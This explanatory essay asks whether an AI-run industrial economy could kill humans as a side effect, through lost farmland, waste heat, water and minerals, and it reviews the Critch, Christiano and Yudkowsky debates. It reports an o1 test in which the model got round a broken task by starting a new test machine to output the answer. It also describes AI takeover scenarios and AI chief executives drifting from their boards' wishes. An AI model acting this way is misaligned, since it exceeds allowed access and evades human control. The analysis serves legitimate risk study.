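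These figures are optimistic in some respects. Leger and colleagues took the bacteria's efficiency from laboratory experiments and left out the energy needed to build the factories. They put the cost at $4 to $5 per kilogram of protein, compared with about $1 for soybean meal. Companies already sell microbial protein, but usually feed the microbes sugar or natural gas.

The factory can also be almost anywhere. *Thermodynamic Constraints on Electromicrobial Protein Production* notes that the process needs no arable land and can run in a closed system. Leger and colleagues report that crops use about 100 times as much water as this process does. People who had lost their fields could therefore make food in a desert or a sealed building if they had power, equipment and spare parts.

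An economy using 200 terawatts could feed everyone on about 6% of its supply, but people might not be able to afford that power. The 1.5 kilowatts needed to feed one person would run one and a half humanoid robots of the kind in Binder's estimates. If the robots' work were worth more than the person could pay for the electricity, a seller who cared only about price would supply the robots. Laws that reserved a small share of power for people would prevent this, and 6% is small enough that even fairly weak concern for humans might be sufficient to reserve it.

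### How Texas is settling a dispute over grid power

People already compete with data centres for electricity, and political decisions settle much of the competition. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered an audit of all the data centres waiting to connect to the state's main grid and said that none could go ahead until it was complete. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) put all requests to connect at over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the grid's record peak demand, with about 90% coming from data centres. Abbott said that "Texans must come first" and wanted to know, among other things, whether the data centres would bring their own power and water.

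Developers will probably never build most of these projects. The data centres in the queue would need nearly eight times as much power as all the world's data centres used on average in 2025. In September the grid operator, ERCOT, excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from its first group study and placed only 66 gigawatts in the top tier, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*.

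Kern (2026), in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase*, explains that Texas law already requires large electricity users to show that they control a site, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and agree to be cut off in an emergency. If power runs short, the grid operator can therefore disconnect a data centre before households, however much the data centre would pay to stay on.

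Companies have won concessions too. DiGangi (2026), in *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, reports that in September Texas's utility regulator dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee and extended deadlines. Abbott also stopped environmental permits for data centres that month, but officials began issuing them again in mid-November. The pause on grid connections still appeared to be in force on 28 November, and ERCOT's findings were due in December.

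In between, Abbott lost the 3 November election to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep approvals paused until legislators passed new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. New York also began a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. The board of Loudoun County in Virginia voted in September to pause new applications.

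Limiting the use of one shared resource can push demand onto another. Jacobs writes in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the Texas order exempts projects with their own power. IBTimes UK describes companies avoiding the grid by installing gas generators on site, often near rural communities. These generators reduce demand on the grid but burn more gas and pollute the air nearby.

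These are ordinary disputes over bills, blackouts, water and noise, not early stages of extinction. The data centres serve human customers, and people on both sides can go to court, lobby and vote. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, humans are no longer a majority of voters by the time the food runs out.

### Water

The world withdraws about 4,000 cubic kilometres of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and underground, and farms take around 70% of it. If all of that became unusable, people could replace it with seawater. Modern desalination plants force seawater through membranes that hold back the salt, which takes about 3.3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Replacing all withdrawals would need

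4 × 10¹² m³ × 3.3 kWh/m³ ≈ 1.3 × 10¹³ kWh a year ≈ 1.5 TW

That is about 7.5% of present energy use. Moving the water inland takes extra energy, because lifting a cubic metre by 1,000 metres uses at least 2.7 kilowatt-hours, nearly as much as removing the salt.

Desalinating only drinking water takes far less power. Someone who drinks three litres a day needs just over one cubic metre a year, and desalinating it takes an average of less than half a watt. Desalinating the water to irrigate one person's food would take about 130 watts at present rates of irrigation. A shortage of fresh water would therefore threaten harvests long before drinking supplies, at least for people with access to the sea and some power.

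Machines might use a lot of water for cooling. A kilogram of water carries away about 2.4 million joules when it evaporates. If an economy using 160 terawatts shed all its heat this way, it would evaporate about 2,100 cubic kilometres a year, roughly half of what people withdraw today. It would have to use some 3,000 terawatts, or 7.2 doublings from today's power use, to evaporate the entire flow of the world's rivers, about 40,000 cubic kilometres a year. It could avoid most of this evaporation by cooling with air or seawater.

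Evaporated water also falls again as rain, though often somewhere else, so running out of water is mainly a local danger. A factory can empty a river that a town relies on, and pumping can drain an aquifer that took thousands of years to fill. Texans in drought-prone areas already worry about how much water data centres use, which is why Abbott's audit covers cooling systems.

### Oxygen

Critch's 2021 list of things that machines might use up includes oxygen in the air, but running out of oxygen is much less likely than losing farmland. The air contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen. The Energy Institute puts carbon dioxide emissions from energy at 35.8 billion tonnes in 2025. Producing that carbon dioxide used about 26 billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning the hydrogen in the same fuels used perhaps another 10 billion. At that rate, it would take about 16,000 years to use up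 half the oxygen, even if plants replaced none of it.

An economy that doubled its use of oxygen every year would reach that point in about 13.5 years, but it would run out of fuel first. Burning all the coal, oil and gas in Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate would lower oxygen only from 20.9% of the air to about 19.9%, which would affect breathing roughly as much as a 400-metre gain in altitude.

Carbon dioxide would do harm long before a lack of oxygen did. Burning enough fuel to halve the oxygen in the air would raise carbon dioxide to about 7.5%, if all of it stayed in the air. Carbon dioxide becomes immediately dangerous to breathe at 4%. The air would still contain about 15% oxygen at that point, which would supply about as much oxygen as normal air does at an altitude of 2,500 metres. The greenhouse effect would have made most of the Earth unlivable well before then.

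Destroying the world's plants would starve people but not suffocate them. If every plant and all the carbon in the soil burned or rotted, this would use less than 1% of the oxygen in the air. The rest would last a very long time, because rocks and volcanic gases remove it slowly.

Rusting metal is no greater threat to the oxygen supply. Iron takes up oxygen as it rusts, but most iron ore is already a kind of rust, and smelters must remove its oxygen to make the metal. If they remove it with hydrogen made from water, making the hydrogen releases about as much oxygen as the iron later takes up.

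### Minerals

People can survive without most of the minerals that an AI economy would mine. A shortage of copper, lithium or rare metals would make people poorer, but would also slow the machines, which need these metals more. Phosphorus is an exception because every crop needs it and nothing can replace it. Farmers get most of their phosphorus from phosphate rock, and known reserves would last about 300 years at the present rate of mining.

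Machines could compete with farms for phosphorus, which some batteries contain. The active material in one common type, lithium iron phosphate, is about one-fifth phosphorus. Storing half a day's output of a 160-terawatt solar economy in such batteries would take about 800 million tonnes of phosphorus, or roughly 40 years' worth of fertiliser at present rates. That is less than a tenth of known reserves, and other batteries use none. Farmers can also recover phosphorus from manure and sewage, so a small community could keep its fields fertile without buying any.

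## Which route would come first, and whether any would reach everyone

An AI industrial economy powered by solar panels on land would use up the farmland long before it overheated the planet, while one powered by fusion would probably overheat the planet first. Neither the loss of farmland nor the heat would kill everyone by itself. Heat comes closest to reaching the last survivors because it spreads everywhere, but only if the economy kept growing on Earth for about ten doublings and nobody stopped it.

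### The limits by energy source

The numbers below are doublings from today's 20 terawatts. In the third case, satellites collect sunlight and beam the power to receivers on the ground. In the fourth, the factories and computers are in space too.

| Limit | Solar panels on land | Nuclear or fusion | Power beamed from space | Power used in space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines cover all cropland, taking it first | 3.0–3.6 | 6.6–11.1 | 5.3 | Never |
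| Machines cover all cropland, taking it last | 5.8 | 9.4–13.8 | 8.1 | Never |
| Cooling evaporates as much water as all rivers carry | Not reached | 7.2 | 7.2 | Never |
| Heat warms the planet by 8 °C | Not reached | 8.1 | 8.1 | Never |
| Oceans begin to evaporate away | Not reached | 10–10.6 | 10–10.6 | Never |
| Half the Earth's sunlight is lost | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached | About 41 |

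An economy powered by solar panels would use up the land before it overheated the planet, because panels add little heat. Panels covering all the cropland, pasture, forest and usable desert would supply about 1,100 terawatts. Even if every panel added as much heat as one on desert sand, the planet would warm by only about 1.6 °C.

The land figures for nuclear and fusion plants cover a range because estimates of how much land the plants need differ widely. People would run short of land before the heat became dangerous only if the highest estimate were right and machines built on farmland before other land. Fresh water could also run short before the heat became dangerous, but plants on the coast could use seawater for cooling.

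The solar column counts electricity, while the nuclear column counts all the heat released, which is about three times the electricity. At 8 °C of warming, fusion plants would supply about 1,800 terawatts of electricity, or 6.5 doublings if counted as in the solar column. Solar and nuclear economies would therefore reach their limits at more similar sizes than they appear to in the table.

The land figures for beamed power assume a NASA design from the 1970s, in which a receiver of about 100 square kilometres supplied five gigawatts. Such receivers are an open mesh that lets most sunlight through, so crops could grow underneath, and heat would probably become a threat before loss of land did.

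The last row, for power used in space, assumes that panels surround the Sun inside the Earth's orbit and turn a quarter of the light they catch into electricity. The Sun gives off about 380 trillion terawatts, so panels that blocked half its light would supply nearly 50 trillion. The Earth would still receive most of the energy as infrared from the warm panels, but plants cannot grow on infrared.

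### Survivors in refuges

The limit an economy reaches first may not be the one that kills the last people. Once machines had covered 99% of the land, taking the rest would add only 1% to their power supply, or about five days' growth at one doubling a year. The economy would gain little by building on the last steep or cloudy valleys, but if it never exempted any land, it would reach them within days.

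Depletion would also leave survivors, because farmers who keep fertile land would survive being priced out, and an AI economy could not use up the oxygen in the air. The loss of sunlight would reach every farm on Earth, but only after about 41 doublings.

Heat would reach even mountains and islands that no machine occupies. Air cools by about 6.5 °C for each kilometre of height, so people in the highlands would outlast people on the plains. But after warming reached 8 °C, the economy would have to double only about twice more before the oceans began to evaporate away. If it doubled every year, high ground would give people roughly two more years, plus a few more while the oceans warmed.

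A cooled shelter could last longer. Making food from electricity takes about 1.5 kilowatts per person, and pumping out the resulting heat would bring the total to at least 2 kilowatts. Rock insulates well, so warming at the surface would take about three centuries to reach a depth of 100 metres. Heat alone would therefore not kill people in a deep shelter with its own reactor. But unlike the mud where anaerobes survived the rise of oxygen, the shelter would need maintenance, and the people inside would die when a part failed that they couldn't replace.

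### The extinction argument in five premises

For the side effects of an AI economy to kill everyone, all of these would have to be true:

1. The economy grows many more doublings on Earth.
2. It does not need the living world.
3. Nobody with power protects human habitat.
4. The damage reaches every refuge before growth stops or moves away.
5. Nobody deliberately kills all the humans first.

An argument with five premises can be weaker than it sounds. If each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, all five would hold only about a third of the time. But the premises are not independent. If nobody protects farmland, for example, growth is also less likely to stop.

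The premises place different demands on each route.

| Premise | Poisoning by waste (heat) | Depletion of a shared input | Conversion of space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Growth on Earth | 8 to 10 doublings | One or two before pricing out could begin | 3 to 6 doublings |
| 2. No need for the living world | Machines must work in heat that kills people | Machines must do without food | Machines must do without farms and forests |
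| 3. No protection | No country can protect its own climate alone | Any state could ration food or power | Any state or owner could keep land for farming |
| 4. No refuge left | Only cooled shelters remain | Farmers who keep their land survive | Machines must take every fertile patch |
| 5. No deliberate killing first | People have years of warning in which to resist | Hungry people riot early | People defend their land from the start |

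### Growth without the living world

Depletion requires the least growth to do serious harm, because it could begin pricing people out after one or two doublings. Waste heat requires the most. At the present growth rate of 1.3% a year, it would take more than four centuries to cause 8 °C of warming. It is therefore hard to believe that there would be many doublings without something like an industrial explosion.

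Some advocates of fast growth estimate that the Earth could support 100 trillion humanoid robots on 5% of its sunlight. That would take 10,000 terawatts, or about nine doublings of current world energy use. Averaged over the Earth's entire surface, oceans included, this is 20 watts per square metre, while today's solar farms supply only 10 to 15. On that estimate, the number of robots would reach its limit only after solar panels had covered every field.

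In the last version of Critch's story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, automated organisations build factories that take six hours to assemble, and each factory produces five more every day. That is more than two doublings a day, compared with Binder's estimate of about one a year. Critch says the speed is not his main point, and nobody has shown that mines and smelters could copy themselves so quickly.

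Past societies could not have met the second premise. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes relied on people, and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs. Full automation would remove that limit. But if the machines still needed people for even one job, they would have to keep some alive, though perhaps very few. A community of 10,000 technicians could live on about 15 square kilometres of good farmland. Keeping them alive might prevent extinction, but not the deaths of almost everyone else.

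### Costs that firms pass on to others

An externality is a harm that someone's activity imposes on other people. Competing firms often cause such harm even when they would all be better off if none of them did.

Suppose 100 companies each earn $10 billion a year from fusion plants. The heat from each company's plants does $5 billion of damage, spread evenly over all 100 companies, and each company could prevent the damage from its own plants for $2 billion. A company that paid would save itself only $50 million, so none pays, and each ends the year with $5 billion. If they all paid, each would end with $8 billion, so a law that forced them to pay would make every company richer.

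Now suppose the damage falls entirely on people outside the companies. Each company keeps $10 billion if it does nothing and $8 billion if it pays, so the companies would not agree to pay even if they could coordinate perfectly. An AI industrial economy would be closer to this second case, because its machines could tolerate conditions that kill people. Protection would have to come from owners, voters or governments with power over the companies.

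Governments compete too. In one version of Critch's story, some countries loosen their rules to attract automated companies, and their economies boom. Countries with stricter rules then loosen theirs or lose influence. A later reviewer of Critch's post thought the stories assumed too much efficiency, since large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers may object to the changes.

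### Christiano's objection to Critch

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked why the companies in the story would harm their own shareholders. An aligned AI does what the people it works for want. If food became desperately short, Christiano argued, an aligned AI running a company would work as hard to secure food for the owners as it had to build factories. Competition explains why companies produce and reinvest a great deal, but not why the proceeds never reach their owners. He concluded that the AI in the story must be misaligned, which would make the disaster an ordinary failure of alignment.

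He also thought that looking after people would cost too little to put anyone at a serious competitive disadvantage. He estimated that if one group saved 95% of its income and everyone else saved 99%, the group's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is nearer a third, which makes his point stronger. That growth is about 13 doublings, by which point a solar-powered economy would have run out of land and a fusion-powered one would have overheated the planet.

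Critch replied that alignment comes in degrees and can weaken over time. In his scenario, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct its course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without them, even after it warns that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree, and antitrust law may make agreement harder. Critch therefore thinks extra researchers would do more good by studying how companies and countries can bargain than by working on alignment.

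Christiano answered that an AI which keeps its owners happy day to day while drifting away from what they want is a standard example of misalignment. Part of the disagreement is about how much work the meetings would take. If a small team could correct the AI in a few days, competition is mainly to blame for the skipped meetings, but if correcting it took nearly as much effort as training it, the AI was badly misaligned from the start.

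Carl Shulman, another participant in the discussion, argued that governments would step in. The United States, its allies and China control a large part of the world economy, and they have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than preventing human extinction. If their AI advisers told them honestly what was coming, a handful of governments could force a slowdown. Shulman acknowledged that this might fail if AI let small companies or countries match the great powers.

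Critch thought the danger could grow too gradually to provoke such a response. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares more about efficiency emerges within one of them, and its companies make that culture stronger. By the time the leaders notice, they can't suppress the group, and the other culture has to copy it to keep up.

Christiano's point about how little an economy would have to give up is stronger for land than for heat. Feeding everyone takes about 12 million square kilometres. A solar-powered economy that left that much farmland alone and used all the other suitable land would give up about 11% of its power, or two months' growth at one doubling a year. Limiting waste heat to 1 °C of warming would stop a fusion-powered economy's growth after about five doublings, unless it moved that growth into space. Owners who cared only slightly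 about other people might leave the farmland alone but refuse to limit waste heat.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. That need is easy to overlook because it has always existed, but AI could remove it without any machine trying to seize power.

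Losses in one area would then make it harder to resist losses in another. Companies that replaced their workers would have more money to spend on lobbying, and the laws they obtained would help them replace more workers. A cultural movement that destroys its own followers usually dies out with them, but one that AI systems spread could keep going. Firms and families might also stop investing in human skills before machines had fully replaced those skills, because they expected them to lose their value.

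Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. They think absolute disempowerment could plausibly end in extinction, but most of their paper is about losing influence, and it does not explain how the last people would die. It compares powerless humans to cattle on an industrial farm, "fed and housed by systems they neither comprehend nor influence", and cattle are in no danger of extinction. The paper gives good reasons to doubt that people could protect their habitat, but for humans to go extinct, the physical damage would still have to reach everyone.

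Critch gives a more direct reason to expect no protection. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, another posting of his 2024 essay, he expects a significant and increasingly powerful group of people to accept human extinction. He proposes strengthening industries that care for people, such as healthcare, so that some rich companies always have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive. He calls this regulatory capture on behalf of humanity.

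One reader asked how people could keep such influence without economic, political or military power. Critch agreed that they could not, and said people must keep some power over machines. Another reader pointed out that people who strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's wealth and power. If so, the main difficulty would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and on what would prevent it.

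### Whether growth would move into space

Space has far more energy than the Earth. The economy could double about 13 times before it used as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth, and 31 more times before it matched the Sun's whole output. A panel in constant sunlight in space supplies about twenty times as much power as the same area of a solar farm. Optimists conclude that machines would leave the Earth alone.

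But machines that could expand into space wouldn't have to leave the Earth. People still mine metal in Australia, although the asteroids contain more, because it's cheaper. Machines would probably also choose the cheapest option, and deserts and farmland are much easier to reach than orbit. Expansion into space would protect people only if it became cheaper than further growth on Earth soon enough, or if someone made the machines leave.

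Several companies want to move computing into orbit. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a satellite carrying one of Nvidia's AI chips in November 2025. The same month, Google announced plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027. In January 2026, SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. It suggested that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year could add 100 gigawatts of computing annually.

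A hundred gigawatts would be nearly twice what the world's data centres used on average in 2025, but only 0.5% of the world's energy use, which is about 20 terawatts. If SpaceX added 100 gigawatts every year, it would take 200 years to reach 20 terawatts. If it doubled the amount each year, it would take less than eight.

Launching a satellite takes little energy compared with what it could generate. A large rocket burns roughly 500 million joules of fuel for each kilogram it lifts, and a satellite that produced 100 watts per kilogram would generate that much energy in about two months. Cooling is harder, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A flat radiator at 27 °C can shed at most about 900 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a gigawatt of computing would need more than a square kilometre of radiators.

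The satellites would also depend on chip factories, mines and launch sites on the ground. Orbital computing could relieve pressure on land and electricity grids, but most of an AI economy's growth would come from heavy industry, which would stay on Earth under these plans.

### Yudkowsky's sunlight argument

Even if machines did move into space, they might not leave the Earth its light. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, imagines them surrounding the Sun with collectors. To keep the Earth alive, they would have to leave a gap. If the Earth's radius is *R* and its distance from the Sun is *d*, the share of sunlight passing through the gap is

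(*R*/2*d*)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 4.5 parts in ten billion. For the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, with a fortune of $170 billion, the same share would be about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Likewise, a machine with no interest in people would not give up even a tiny part of its income for them.

Trade would not necessarily protect people. By the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but the law assumes that both continue to exist. It did not protect horses once cars replaced them, because a horse's work could be worth less than its feed. Similarly, machines might get more from using the sunlight themselves than from anything people could offer in exchange for it.

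Yudkowsky also expects companies to keep building AI that pursues its goals persistently, because persistence is how it solves hard problems. He cites a security test of OpenAI's o1 model in which the computer it was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found another way into the test system, started a new copy of the computer and set it to output the answer.

His claim is narrower than the title of his essay suggests. He is answering people who say that the solar system is so large that even an uncaring superintelligence would be safe. He accepts that a superintelligence that cared about people could easily keep them alive. Human bodies use about 800 gigawatts in total, 4% of the world's present energy use.

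Critics reply that even slight concern for people might be enough for an AI to keep them alive. In a comment on Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. He expected that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI's growth by "more like a month than a year". He put the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%.

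Others object to the comparison with Arnault. He has given roughly $100 million to charity, so he does give away small shares of his fortune, although not to any stranger who asks. People would also be asking an AI to let them keep something they already had. A closer comparison might be a billionaire who takes over a tiny business and must decide whether to let its founder keep the $77 a year the business used to earn.

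These replies depend on the AI having the right kind of slight concern. It might care more about some other use of the Earth, or want to preserve people in a form they would hate. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* compares how much the AI would have to give up to keep people alive through an industrial expansion with how strongly it wants to do so. If machines were taking the Earth apart for materials, for example, people would need artificial habitats, which would require the AI to give up much more than leaving a gap in the collectors would.

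The figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion also applies only to machines that already control most of the Sun's output. Before they expand into space, they have only the Earth's resources, and protecting its climate could require them to give up most of their possible growth. So an AI that would later spare the Earth's sunlight might still overheat the planet before then.

### Whether deliberate killing would come first

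Levin argues in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that humans would fight back if an AI economy were destroying the places they live, so an industrial explosion could kill them incidentally only if they lost all power almost at once. He expects an AI takeover to kill either relatively few people or everyone. Soares makes a related point from the machines' side, asking, "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?"

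Redwood Research lists industrial expansion as one of three main reasons people might die in an AI takeover. An AI might also kill people to gain or keep power, or because it wanted them dead. If it did so before the heat or hunger became lethal, people could still die out, but not as a side effect of industrial expansion.

In a solar-powered economy, the conflict could start with the first evictions, when most people were still alive and able to resist. Waste heat might not cause mass deaths until after about eight doublings, which leaves more time for a war to start. In the fast version of Critch's story, the automated organisations avoid a fight by handing out free houses, cars and yachts. This makes a slow death without a war possible, but only if most people misunderstand what is happening for years.

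Another objection, from a reader of Critch's 2024 essay, is that technology able to build an economy without humans would probably also make it easy to kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident. If so, something faster would kill everyone before slow industrial harm could.

Critch agreed that extinction within the next ten years would most likely come from a sudden loss of control. But he was also considering deaths that might continue until 2050, long after they had become inevitable. If people kept control of the first AGI systems and then gradually handed over the economy, dangerous technology could exist for years without anyone using it to kill everyone. His argument requires people, or the AI systems they rely on, to prevent both deliberate attacks and accidents throughout that time while failing to protect farmland and the climate.

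In the essay, Critch put the chance of extinction through losing control of one of the first AGI systems at about 35%, and the chance of extinction after people gradually give up control at another 50%, for a total of 85%. The two figures do not overlap, because if an AI seized control and people then died from its industry, he would count that in the 35%. He expected most of the gradual cases to become inevitable between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. He put the chance of this at 44%, but also described it as 80% of the 50%, which is 40%.

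These are Critch's personal judgements, not calculations from a model. In 2021 he put the chance that competing cultures would lose control of their technology and cause human extinction this century at at least 10%, and the chance of a takeover by a single system at no more than about 3%. The categories differ slightly, but the change shows how far one informed person's estimates can move in three years. The 50% includes deaths from armed conflict, so it is not an estimate for non-hostile extinction alone.
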